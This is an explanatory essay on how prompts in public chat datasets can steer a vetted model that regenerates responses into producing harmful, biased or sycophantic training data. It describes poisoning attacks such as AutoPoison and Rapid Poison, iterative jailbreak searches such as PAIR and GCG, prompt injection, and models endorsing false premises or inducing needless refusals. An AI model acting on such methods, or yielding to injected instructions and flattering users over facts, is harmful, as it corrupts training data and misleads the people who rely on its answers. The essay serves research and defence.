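# How untrusted prompts can steer a trusted model into harmful or biased training data

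## What does regenerating the responses fix, and what does it leave to whoever wrote the prompts?

To build a chat assistant, developers start with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on pairs of a prompt (what a user might ask) and a response (what a good assistant would answer). Collections of these pairs are called instruction datasets. Many are free to download, and often nobody knows who wrote the prompts.

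Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to each response in the dataset, given its prompt. Write θ for the model's parameters and D for the dataset. The developer looks for the θ that maximises

Σ log P_θ(y | x), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D.

The sum has no term for whether y is true or safe, so a bad response counts as much as a good one. Training on a bad response also shifts the model's answers to prompts that resemble x. A developer who likes a dataset's prompts but distrusts its responses can therefore use regeneration, which keeps the prompts and replaces the responses with new ones written by a vetted model. The prompts that are kept form the prompt pool, the vetted model is the regenerator, and the student is the model later trained on the new pairs.

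### Why the prompts are worth keeping

Good responses are now easy to produce, but realistic prompts still have to come from people. The best-known public source of them is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a chat log built by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account required, to anyone who agreed to let their transcripts be published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, it collected about a million conversations in 68 languages from 204,736 internet addresses. User messages in WildChat average almost 300 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 20 in Alpaca, an older dataset with model-written prompts.

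Such prompts improve the student. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that removing WildChat from the training mix lowered the student's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.4 to 7.5. In that test, a judge model compares chat answers with a reference. The student's safety average rose from 93.1 to 95.2. The recipe had kept GPT-4's original responses to its 100,000 WildChat prompts, so both changes reflect the prompts and the responses together.

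Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, kept the prompts and changed only the responses. They had more than 50 open models answer WildChat prompts, then fine-tuned the same small base model separately on 250,000 conversations from each of six of those models. AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 13.4 to 41.0 depending on which model had written the responses. Their final mix, built around 246,750 conversations answered by Qwen2.5-72B, beat the Tülu 3 mix on average across nine benchmarks with about 40% as many samples. They wrote no new prompts for it. The benchmarks test chat quality, knowledge and instruction following, so they would not detect a political lean.

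Large developers now routinely regenerate responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models from the same institute, lists 302,406 WildChat prompts in the fine-tuning set for its chat model and describes replacing completions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For the reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 answered about 83,000 WildChat prompts. NVIDIA used Qwen3-235B-A22B to answer roughly 550,000 WildChat prompts for *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), and its successor, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), uses new responses to prompts from both WildChat and LMSYS, another public chat log.

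Regenerating the responses removes outdated answers and anything planted in the old responses, but it also adds the regenerating model's own faults to the data. NVIDIA's audits for *Nemotron 3 Nano* found that some teacher models occasionally promoted nationalistic narratives, and the company filtered out the telltale phrases. Regeneration leaves the prompts unchanged. It may also leave some old responses in multi-turn conversations, which make up about 41% of WildChat. If a developer regenerates only the last answer, the earlier ones remain in the model's context.

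### What the attacker controls

Every regenerated example depends on two pieces of text. An outsider writes the prompt x. The developer writes the system prompt s, the standing instructions that the regenerator reads before x. The regenerator R then samples a response:

y ~ R( · | s, x).

The pair (x, y) goes into the dataset. An attacker who has slipped prompts into the pool directly controls only some of the x's. But R's output distribution depends on x, so whoever picks x also picks the distribution y comes from.

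A steering prompt is one that makes the regenerator answer worse than it would answer a plain version of the same request. If q(y) scores the quality of a response and x₀ is the plain version, x steers when

E[q(y) | s, x] < E[q(y) | s, x₀].

The inequality does not include intent. Applying the inequality takes judgement, because removing a role-play frame or a stated opinion can change what the person asked for.

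Developers can use a system prompt to counter an untrusted prompt's influence on the response. In the safety data for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA put unsafe prompts inside its own templates. The templates for self-harm prompts, for instance, encourage the use of suicide-prevention helplines. If a developer uses such instructions during generation but leaves them out of the training pair, the student learns to give the careful answer to the prompt x without them.

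An attacker who controls only the prompts is in a much weaker position than most research on data poisoning assumes. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) describes the basic attack as adding a trigger to some training inputs and changing their labels, so that the finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears. These terms come from image classification, where a label is a category such as "stop sign". In supervised fine-tuning, the label is the response. In feedback poisoning, the attacker instead rates responses that a model has written, and the developer trains on the ratings.

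| Setting | Who writes the prompt | Who writes the response | Who sets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data poisoning | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker (the response is the label) |
| Feedback poisoning | Attacker or another user | The developer's model | Attacker, through ratings |
| Regenerated responses | Attacker, for part of the pool | Regenerator, under the developer's system prompt | Regenerator (the response is the label) |

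*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that prompts alone can still be enough to corrupt training data in a related setting, where a trusted model generates data for training a safety classifier. The attacker could submit only jailbreak prompts and had no control over the labels or harmless examples.

### AutoPoison

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced AutoPoison, an attack that shows both what regeneration stops and what it lets through. In AutoPoison, the attacker runs the model that writes the responses. The attacker puts an extra request in front of an ordinary instruction (to mention a fast-food brand, or to explain why the question cannot be answered) and sends both to GPT-3.5-turbo. The attacker then removes the extra request and pairs the response with the original instruction.

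Models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, with 1% to 10% of them poisoned. As the poisoned share rose, the fine-tuned models mentioned the brand name in more of their answers to unrelated test questions. The poisoned responses were also hard to spot because a model had written them. The planted refusals had a perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model) of 3.68, slightly lower than the 3.90 of the clean responses they replaced.

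Regenerating the responses removes AutoPoison's poison, which is entirely in the response. A sound regenerator that sees only the innocent instruction has no reason to mention hamburgers. But AutoPoison gets its poisoned responses by putting text in front of the question that asks a capable model to include the planted feature. An attacker who can supply only prompts can leave such text in x, where the regenerator will read it. AutoPoison discards that text, whereas here it stays in the pool, where the developer can look for it.

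### Why synthetic data resists ordinary poison

The most direct evidence that model-written data is safe from poisoning comes from the reverse set-up, in which the prompts are clean and the model that writes the responses is poisoned. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on data with 2% poison, had it answer ordinary queries, and counted how many of the new responses carried the poison.

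Very little of the planted behaviour reached the synthetic data. One standard attack made the poisoned model refuse every test request that contained its trigger, yet the behaviour appeared in only 0.02% of the data. Another attack succeeded completely in teaching the model a false mathematical fact, but that fact appeared in only 0.22% of the data. Liang and colleagues put the general rate below 0.1%, although the highest rate in their tables is 1.1%, for one attack.

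The explanation lies in the queries. Across more than four million of them, from public datasets of the kind developers use, the share that touched a poisoned topic was between 0.00% and 0.24%. A model with a planted bias about one politician rarely gets to show it when almost nobody asks about him. As a rough rule,

share of bad responses ≈ (share of prompts that can set off the fault) × (how often they do).

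Because the first factor is 0.24%, even a poison that always worked would affect about one response in four hundred. Liang and colleagues infer that poisoning more of the model's training data, even 40% of it, would not help the attacker, because the attacker cannot control which queries the developer sends.

That assumption fails here. They list public fine-tuning datasets and real users' queries among the places a developer would get the queries, and outsiders write both. An attacker who contributes prompts directly sets the first factor, which is the attacker's share of the pool. In an invented example, an attacker supplies 3,000 of a pool's 300,000 prompts, and three in ten of those steer the regenerator successfully. The dataset then holds 900 bad responses, or 0.3%, which is more than most of the ordinary attacks achieved. To reach the 1% at which the AutoPoison experiments began, the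 attacker would have to supply 10,000 prompts.

The second factor now works in the developer's favour. A sound regenerator has no planted weakness, so the attacker has to find prompts that work on a model, and under a system prompt, that they may never have seen. The low infection rates therefore don't measure how well regeneration resists steering prompts. The reasoning about the match between poison and queries still applies, and the second half of the same study supports it. The Virus Infection Attack hides the poison inside ordinary training examples, so that the poisoned model repeats it when asked about something else. In the best case for the attacker, this raised the poisoned share of the synthetic data to about 88%. The earlier resistance had depended on a mismatch between poison and queries, which someone who writes the prompts can also remove by choosing the queries.

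### What can go wrong, and who causes it

The most obvious bad outcome is a harmful response. A jailbreak-like prompt gets the regenerator to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection does the same through text inside a document or web page, which the model follows as if its operator had written it. Other failures look harmless individually. If a question contains a false premise, the regenerator may build on it instead of correcting it. A stated opinion can lead to sycophancy, where the answer shifts towards what the user seems to believe at the expense of accuracy. Loaded wording can produce a slant, where many responses lean the same way even though each would pass inspection alone.

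Needless refusals also belong on the list. AutoPoison made them a goal of its attack because a model that declines reasonable requests with plausible excuses is less useful but doesn't look broken. They can also occur without an attacker, when a harmless prompt sounds alarming or the developer's own system prompt is too strict. *Tulu 3* found that training on contrasting prompts, including safe ones that resemble unsafe ones, helped keep its models from over-refusing.

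A prompt's effect on the student therefore depends on how the regenerator responds to it. The same dangerous request teaches the student to refuse if the regenerator refuses, and to comply if it complies. The training mix for the smaller *Olmo 3* reasoning model deliberately includes 41,100 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests, with responses from DeepSeek R1. Removing every prompt that looks hostile can also make the student less safe. The Tülu 3 student's safety average dropped from 93.1 to 74.7 without its safety datasets, which contain many such prompts.

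Much of the steering in a public pool of prompts comes from people with no interest in training data. Zhao and colleagues looked for the seven most common jailbreak prompts in WildChat, a dataset that other people now use for training, and found 9,845 uses. Many of these prompts were exact copies of texts circulating online. One appeared 3,903 times, from 211 users. Depending on the prompt, between 16% and 71% of the attempts drew a response that an automatic toxicity check flagged. Those rates are for the GPT models of 2023 and 2024 and do not predict how a current regenerator would respond. These users wanted erotica. Of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool marked as toxic, 88.5% were sexual.

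The counts also show that a small group can put thousands of steering prompts into a public log without trying. Exact copies are easy to remove. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild (2026)*, a study of what users ask, kept WildChat's prompts and discarded its outdated responses. It removed duplicates, then every prompt that began with a jailbreak prefix its team had noticed. Reworded copies would remain after both steps.

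Developers have known for some time that public collections of user prompts contain unsuitable material. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes removing LMSYS prompts flagged as potentially unsafe from the supervised data "to avoid eliciting undesired dialogue", but keeping them for preference tuning, a later stage in which the model learns from comparisons of better and worse responses. The *Olmo 3* team capped WildChat at 35% of one preference-tuning mix and remarked in a footnote that anyone who had read its prompts for a month would do the same. But a safety filter won't flag a polite question just because it rests on a false premise.

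## How do adversarial prompts get harmful or dictated answers from a vetted model?

A hostile prompt can get past the regenerator's refusals, or it can change the task. Jailbreak-like prompts keep the same request but phrase it differently, for example as role-play, as fiction or with a claim that the user holds some licence. Prompt injections substitute a different request. For instance, a user may want a summary of a web page, but the regenerator instead follows an instruction in the page.

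Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against injection, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself, such as an order to praise a company or write a paragraph on another subject. To resist it, the model has to work out whose instructions to follow. Developers therefore test for jailbreaks and injections separately, as in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and a model can get better at resisting one while getting worse at resisting the other. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. But it was Anthropic's most robust model up to then on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text sits in material that the model reads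 during a task.

Injection is harder to define in a regenerated chat dataset, because the whole prompt usually comes as the user's message and the regenerator is supposed to do what users ask. If the message asks for a compliment to some company at the end of every paragraph, a regenerator that writes the compliments is following instructions. The same request is an injection if it appears inside other material, such as an article the user wants translated. It is also an injection if the developer puts each prompt into a template, such as "Write a balanced answer to the question below," and text in the question contradicts the template.

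Anthropic's prompt injection tests cover coding, computer use and web browsing. In those settings, hostile text usually reaches the model through a tool, so the model has some indication that the text is material to process rather than instructions to follow. It has no such indication when an article is pasted into a user's message, so good results on these tests probably apply only partly to that case.

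### Why refusals depend on wording

A model learns to refuse mostly in post-training, from examples of requests it should decline. By then, pre-training has taught it to read nearly every form of text, including dialects, ciphers, legal drafting and film scripts. The refusal examples cover a small part of that range, so the model can understand a dangerous request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it.

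Post-training also teaches the model behaviors that can conflict. Most of the examples reward it for following instructions, keeping to a format or staying in character, and far fewer reward it for declining. A prompt that gives the model many reasons to stay in character can get it to comply with a request it would otherwise decline, even when the request is stated openly.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The results show that whether a model refuses can depend heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. One of the defences tested replaces words in the prompt with synonyms. On hand-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the share that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed to refuse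 from 81.6% to 27.3%. On plain harmful requests to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it raised the share from 26.0% to 46.6%, even though the synonyms weren't chosen to get around refusals. Some of those extra failures may be harmless answers to garbled questions, since the measure counts any response that isn't a refusal.

The same team switched off the written reasoning in three of the DeepSeek models and gave them adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. The models were then much safer. Their weights hadn't changed, so they could refuse these prompts but lost that ability when they reasoned first. Developers who regenerate responses to train a reasoning model can't easily switch the reasoning off, because it is part of what they want the student to learn.

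### How prompts evolve

Nobody has to understand any of this to find a prompt that works. An attacker can take a request the model refuses, have another model rewrite it many times, try every version, and keep the one that got furthest. The winner becomes the starting point for the next round. With R as the regenerator and s as its system prompt, each round picks

x_(t+1) = the rewrite x′ of x_t with the highest score S(x′, y′), where y′ ~ R( · | s, x′).

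For an attacker who wants harmful compliance, S measures how fully the response y′ carries out the original request. The loop produces an evolved instruction. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a widely used version of this loop, an attacker model writes a prompt, a judge model scores the target's response, and the attacker model receives the score before trying again. PAIR's prompts read like ordinary prose. An older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), swaps word fragments using the target's internal gradients and often produces gibberish.

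Researchers now run such searches on a large scale. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker model against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. People do something similar by hand when they copy a jailbreak from a forum, change a few lines and post the version that worked. This helps explain why a few texts account for so many of the jailbreak attempts in WildChat.

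Search weakens the comfort that a low average rate of compliance gives. If each rewrite has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n rewrites works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each rewrite has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 works is about 64%. Real rewrites resemble each other, so their chances aren't independent and the true figure could be well below this. But the attacker submits only a rewrite that worked, so the regenerator receives a prompt that has already succeeded at least once.

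Adversarial prompts planted in a public dataset have to work on whichever model the developer chooses to regenerate the answers, which may not be the model they worked on before. The PAIR and GCG prompts that Chen and colleagues used had to transfer in this way, because they came from a standard benchmark and were not tuned to the six models. The models still failed to refuse 44.4% to 69.1% of the PAIR prompts and 26.2% to 52.5% of the GCG prompts.

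Instructions can also be evolved for benign purposes. Evol-Instruct, a method introduced with the WizardLM models in 2023, has a model rewrite ordinary instructions to make them harder. A rewrite may add a constraint, require more reasoning steps or make a general question specific. Other rewrites produce a new instruction on a rarer topic. The method is meant to give the student model more demanding training examples, and it does not reward harm. It is also less selective than a jailbreak search, because it keeps every rewrite that doesn't fail, while PAIR searches for the highest score.

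One of the method's rules for spotting failures discards an instruction as too hard if the response is short and contains the word "sorry". But many models also refuse dangerous requests with a short apology. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 dangerous requests, and the regenerator gives a short apology to 950 and answers 50. The rule deletes the 950 refusals and keeps the 50 answers, so every dangerous request left in the dataset comes with an answer. Any developer who treats refusals as failed generations can produce the same result, even without an attacker.

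### How often it works on current models

The tests of current models differ in subject, safeguards and what counts as a failure, so their rates can't be used to rank the models. The rates do show that the choice of regenerator and its exact configuration both matter a great deal.

On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattack requests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques and says the improvement also holds over longer interactions. Every test is a hostile request about one subject, so the 8.5% that got through is not a direct estimate of the failure rate in an ordinary pool, where most prompts are innocent.

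The improvement did not carry over smoothly to the next release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance, and he judges that this partly mitigated the problem. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment of biological misuse, describes tests of GPT-6.2 Astra without the separate classifiers that normally screen its biology traffic. An early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this on October 30, received updated versions on November 6, and found that the new variant refused every request on the task. All variants, including the early one, always refused when the full production safeguards were in place.

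That episode matters for vetting a regenerator because two variants with the same model name, a week apart, behaved in nearly opposite ways on one task. Anyone who tested only the finished product would have missed this. A developer who runs a downloaded open-weight model without outside classifiers depends entirely on the refusals trained into the model, which failed here.

The latest evidence on Claude is less precise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 slipped noticeably on some harmlessness measures, though most rates were still very high, and suggests that in many of the apparent failures the model was right and the grading rubric wrong. Anthropic's card for the previous version, 5.1, reports that the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. A developer who calls the model directly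 would have to supply similar instructions. The card also notes that 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Such claims are common in jailbreak-like prompts, and a regenerator has no way to check them.

Fable's safeguards can also change which model writes the answer. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic serves a response from Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Claude Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the same fallback operates during a bulk regeneration run, older models will write some of the answers to the prompts that most worried the developer. Vetting Fable alone would then not cover every model that wrote the dataset. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

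The six small open-weight models do much worse. Chen and colleagues measured the share of prompts that each one failed to refuse without any added defence, and the table gives their results. The DeepSeek models in the table are smaller models fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek R1.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Hand-written jailbreaks | PAIR | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 66.0% | 66.6% | 59.3% | 64.4% |
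| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 52.9% | 81.6% | 44.4% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 50.6% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.0% | 88.7% | 58.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.4% | 80.4% | 61.7% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 67.0% | 71.4% | 69.1% | 61.6% |

The columns use different sets of requests, so comparisons along a row are rough. Even so, the Qwen3 models and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model seem to fail for different reasons. The Qwen3 models refuse about three-quarters of plain harmful requests but comply when the wording becomes adversarial. The DeepSeek model fails on about two-thirds of the requests with or without adversarial wording, so the wording barely steers it. Cleaning up the phrasing wouldn't help there, so the developer needs a different regenerator.

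None of the six is among the larger open models that NVIDIA and the Olmo 3 team used to regenerate WildChat responses, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B and the full DeepSeek R1. These larger models may well refuse more often. The figures are a reason not to assume that an open model is safe because it comes from a well-known family, but they don't estimate how many harmful answers are in the Nemotron or Olmo datasets.

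The column of hand-written jailbreaks is probably the most relevant to a public pool of old chat logs. These prompts come from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared texts that had worked for them, and WildChat's users were copying similar texts. They succeeded on the GPT models of 2023 and 2024, but many recycled jailbreaks had evidently stopped working on OpenAI's models by December 2025. To test GPT-5.2 that month, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests for disallowed content. It first had to remove the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely, because otherwise the scores bunched near the top. Even so, GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on the remaining examples, partly because of grading errors.

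The same old prompts can therefore be nearly harmless with one regenerator and a serious problem with another. The seven jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues counted in WildChat account for roughly 1% of its conversations. In a hypothetical pool of 300,000 prompts with the same proportion, 3,000 would be jailbreak attempts. A regenerator that complies with 70% of them would write 2,100 bad responses, and one that complies with 5% would write 150. An attacker who searches for new prompts that work on a current model could do better than with recycled ones, but would still have to get enough of them into the pool.

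### Rapid Poison

*Rapid Poison*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, follows hostile prompts through a trusted generator and into a trained model, whereas the work described so far only tests how a model responds to them. It is the closest direct evidence on the risk from untrusted prompts. It attacks Rapid Response, a method for keeping safety classifiers up to date that Anthropic has adopted in its own safeguards. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, a trusted model writes several variations of it. The developer labels all of them unsafe, mixes them with harmless queries, and fine-tunes the classifier on the result. The classifier can then recognise the new jailbreak and similar ones.

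Huang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models to write the variations and Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as the classifier. The training set had 6,000 samples, half of them generated jailbreaks and half harmless WildChat queries. A separate model checked that each jailbreak the attacker submitted was still harmful and still pursued its original goal, and only those that passed reached the generator.

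The poisoned submissions met that condition by combining the two mechanisms. Each one was a working jailbreak that also carried an injection written to take effect only when a model was asked for variations of it. The checking model treated each submission as a jailbreak, while the generator followed the injection and wrote harmless questions on a subject the attacker had chosen. Those questions then entered the training set labeled "unsafe", as every generated sample was.

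The generator wrote about three samples from each submission, so 18 poisoned submissions made up about 1% of the 6,000 samples. This is an upper bound, since some injections failed. After training on the set aimed at professional law, the classifier wrongly flagged 98% of harmless professional-law questions. That rate fell to 0% when a model trained to resist injections wrote the variations. When the attack targeted other subjects, the rate was 96% for econometrics and 47% for high school biology. Across the five subjects that Huang and colleagues targeted in turn, the average was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% for subjects they had not targeted. A classifier trained without the poison flagged almost none of these questions.

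The low figure for other subjects helps make the attack practical. A classifier that blocks only law questions might pass a general test, whereas one that blocked everything would never be deployed. An attacker can target some formats just as narrowly. Poisoning with HTML questions led the classifier to flag every HTML question in the test and almost none in other formats. Poisoning with multiple-choice questions had a wider effect, and the classifier also flagged about 22% of plain-text questions from the same benchmark. The paper's other attack did the opposite, making the classifier pass harmful prompts as safe whenever they included a concept the attacker had chosen.

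The experiment used Gemini as the generator partly because GPT and Claude models refused to write variations of jailbreaks, whereas Gemini's interface lets developers adjust its safety filters. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same injections would work on GPT or Claude. But a developer can't count on such refusals when regenerating a chat dataset, because answering a mixed pool of user questions is a routine task and plainly less suspicious than writing more jailbreaks.

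### What carries over to a chat dataset

In Rapid Response, the generator rewrites the submitted prompt to produce training data for a classifier. Each rewrite gets a label fixed in advance, so an attacker can create a mislabeled example just by making the generator change the subject. When developers regenerate responses for a chat dataset, the model answers the prompt, and its response is the label. If an injection makes the model answer a cooking question with a paragraph about law, a simple relevance check could catch the mismatch. The attacker needs a response that fits the prompt but is still harmful or biased.

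To get harmful content, an attacker has to overcome the regenerator's refusals as well as take control of its task. Rapid Poison avoided this problem at the generation stage because it needed only innocuous text from Gemini. An attacker who wants praise for a product or a biased account of a dispute has an easier task, because a vetted model has little reason to refuse either. Anthropic's card offers some indirect support for this, reporting that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts to assert things it knew were false, when it judged that the falsehoods would cause little harm. But models normally trust system prompts more than text in a user's message, so the result doesn't measure how often injected instructions would succeed.

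Attackers also need more prompts than they did in Rapid Response, which generated multiple variations of each submission. A regenerator usually writes one response per prompt, so filling 1% of a 6,000-example dataset would take 60 successful prompts, whereas 18 submissions came close to that share in Rapid Response. The injection is also easier to trace because a regenerated chat dataset keeps the injected instruction next to the response that followed it. Rapid Response trains on the generated variations, which may contain no sign of the injection that produced them.

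The poisoned submissions in Rapid Poison passed inspection because the checking model and the generator received the same text with different tasks, and the injection's effect depended on the task. A developer who has one model screen prompts and another answer them creates a similar difference, so a prompt could in principle look harmless to the screening model and take effect only in the answering model. Huang and colleagues did not test that arrangement. They did test versions of their attack without any injection, and those worked less well, which suggests that much of the damage came from the generator following instructions in text it should only have rewritten.

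## When do false premises and stated opinions pull a model into wrong answers?

A presupposition is something a person assumes in asking a question, and answering the question directly means accepting it. Someone who asks why the ancient Egyptians put the Great Sphinx of Giza east of the Nile presupposes that they did. The Sphinx is west of the river, so the question has a false premise.

When asked why the Egyptians built the Sphinx on the east bank of the Nile, a regenerator can accept the false premise and invent reasons. It can also correct the premise by saying that the Sphinx is on the west bank and explaining why the Egyptians built it there, or it can refuse, perhaps because it can't confirm the location. The correction is the best training example because it gives the right fact and still helps the user. A refusal adds no falsehood to the dataset, but it teaches the student to refuse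 ordinary questions.

### Missing the error or going along with it

A model can miss a false premise because it lacks the relevant fact or because it has the fact but never checks the question against it. In sycophancy, the model has the fact but gives way to what the user seems to believe. These failures can produce identical answers, so the developer has to ask again in neutral terms to find out whether the model has the fact. If the model now puts the Sphinx on the west bank, a missing fact wasn't the cause. A search tool can supply a missing fact, but it may do little for a model that already has the fact and doesn't use it.

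Training on human approval can encourage sycophancy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model trains to score well with the reward model. As a simplified picture, suppose the reward for an answer y is

r(x, y) = a · (y is recognisably correct) + b · (y agrees with the user).

When the user is right, a correct answer also agrees with them, so you can't tell from its rating which quality the raters liked. When the user is wrong, an answer can't both be correct and agree with them, and training favours the agreeable answer if raters reward agreement more than correctness. This is most likely on subjects where raters can't easily recognise a mistake.

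*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2023) found that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's preferred answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024) traced part of this behaviour to the ratings used in training. People, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Developers have since trained against sycophancy, with some success.

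### How strongly the prompt states the claim

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) measures how much a query's wording affects whether a model supports a claim. It uses about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, each put into queries that presuppose the claim with five levels of strength. For the claim that the Sphinx lies east of the Nile, the user in the neutral query asks the model to verify the location. In the mild query the user mentions having heard the claim, and in the firm one the user calls it widely accepted and asks for more evidence. In the fourth the user asks for an article confirming the claim, and in the fifth the user demands a report confirming it. A judge model, which agreed closely with human annotators on a sample, classified whether each response supported the claim.

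The table gives the share of responses that rejected the false claims.

| Model | Reasoning | Neutral | Mild | Firm | Article request | Report demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Off | 72.7% | 59.4% | 47.9% | 30.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Medium | 78.8% | 68.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Off | 73.2% | 64.4% | 65.1% | 49.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | On | 78.9% | 70.5% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 52.9% |
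| GPT-5 Mini | Minimal | 79.2% | 68.3% | 63.2% | 51.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Medium | 79.2% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Off | 82.9% | 77.7% | 74.6% | 62.2% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 84.0% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 70.3% | 58.8% |

The neutral query is the plain version of the request, so each row comes close to measuring steering directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning failed to reject 16% of false claims when the query was neutral and 41% when the query demanded a report. Ignorance can explain most of the 16%, but the other 25 points come from the wording. On true claims, its accuracy rose from 80.3% with the neutral query to 91.4% with the demand. Stronger wording made the model agree more often whether or not the claim was true, as expected from sycophancy.

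Reasoning before answering raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points across the models, but the reasoning versions still failed to reject 26% to 42% of false claims, averaged over the five strengths. Some of the improvement came from a greater tendency to reject claims, whether true or false. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B rejected 67.2% of false claims, up from 54.7%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. When the query asked for an article, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on false claims with reasoning than without.

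The models' written reasoning suggests why the gains were small. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57%, the models expressed doubt but endorsed the claim anyway. In 43%, they picked out supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% of the failures involved made-up evidence, nearly always where the user had asked for an article or report. A developer who trains a reasoning model on the regenerator's reasoning as well as its answers would also be training it on this flawed reasoning.

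These models date from 2025, and another model wrote most of the queries. A demand for a report confirming a claim is partly an instruction, so the lowest figures reflect both obedience to the instruction and agreement with the claim. In either case, the student will see a false report presented as fact.

### Tasks that discourage corrections

Many false claims reach a model inside a request to draft or edit something. In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task. The task versions added background, a required output and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims alone but only 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, which held up best, went from 98.7% to 79.7%. Two small open-weight models still corrected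 about half of the claims inside a task, far more than GPT-5.1, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a safer choice.

These rates probably overstate how often the model would fail on a single ordinary request. Each claim came in up to ten task versions, and the figures appear to count it as uncorrected if the model complied with any of them. The instruction against extra comments also more or less rules out corrections. But both prompt writers and the developer can include such an instruction. A regeneration template that fixes the output format and forbids commentary could suppress corrections across a whole dataset.

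Chen, Lin and colleagues treat this as separate from sycophancy, because the pressure comes from the task and not from the user's beliefs. Ignorance doesn't explain it either, since the models had corrected the same claims when they were presented alone. In Qwen3.5-9B, the claim's internal representation was almost the same whether it appeared alone or inside a task, and the model assigned the false words about the same probability. But inside a task, the model's early layers attended much less to the claim. When the researchers added a signal associated with correcting to the model's middle layers, the correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%. A developer can only do this with an open-weight regenerator, because it requires access to the model's internals.

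### Users and cited sources

A prompt can also attribute a false claim to someone else, which often misleads models more than stating it as the user's opinion. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a short note endorsing a wrong answer. One version of the note credited the answer to a verified source. In another, the user claimed to be an expert and said they were fairly sure of it. In seven of the models, the verified-source note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had otherwise got right. In the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it overturned 0.6%.

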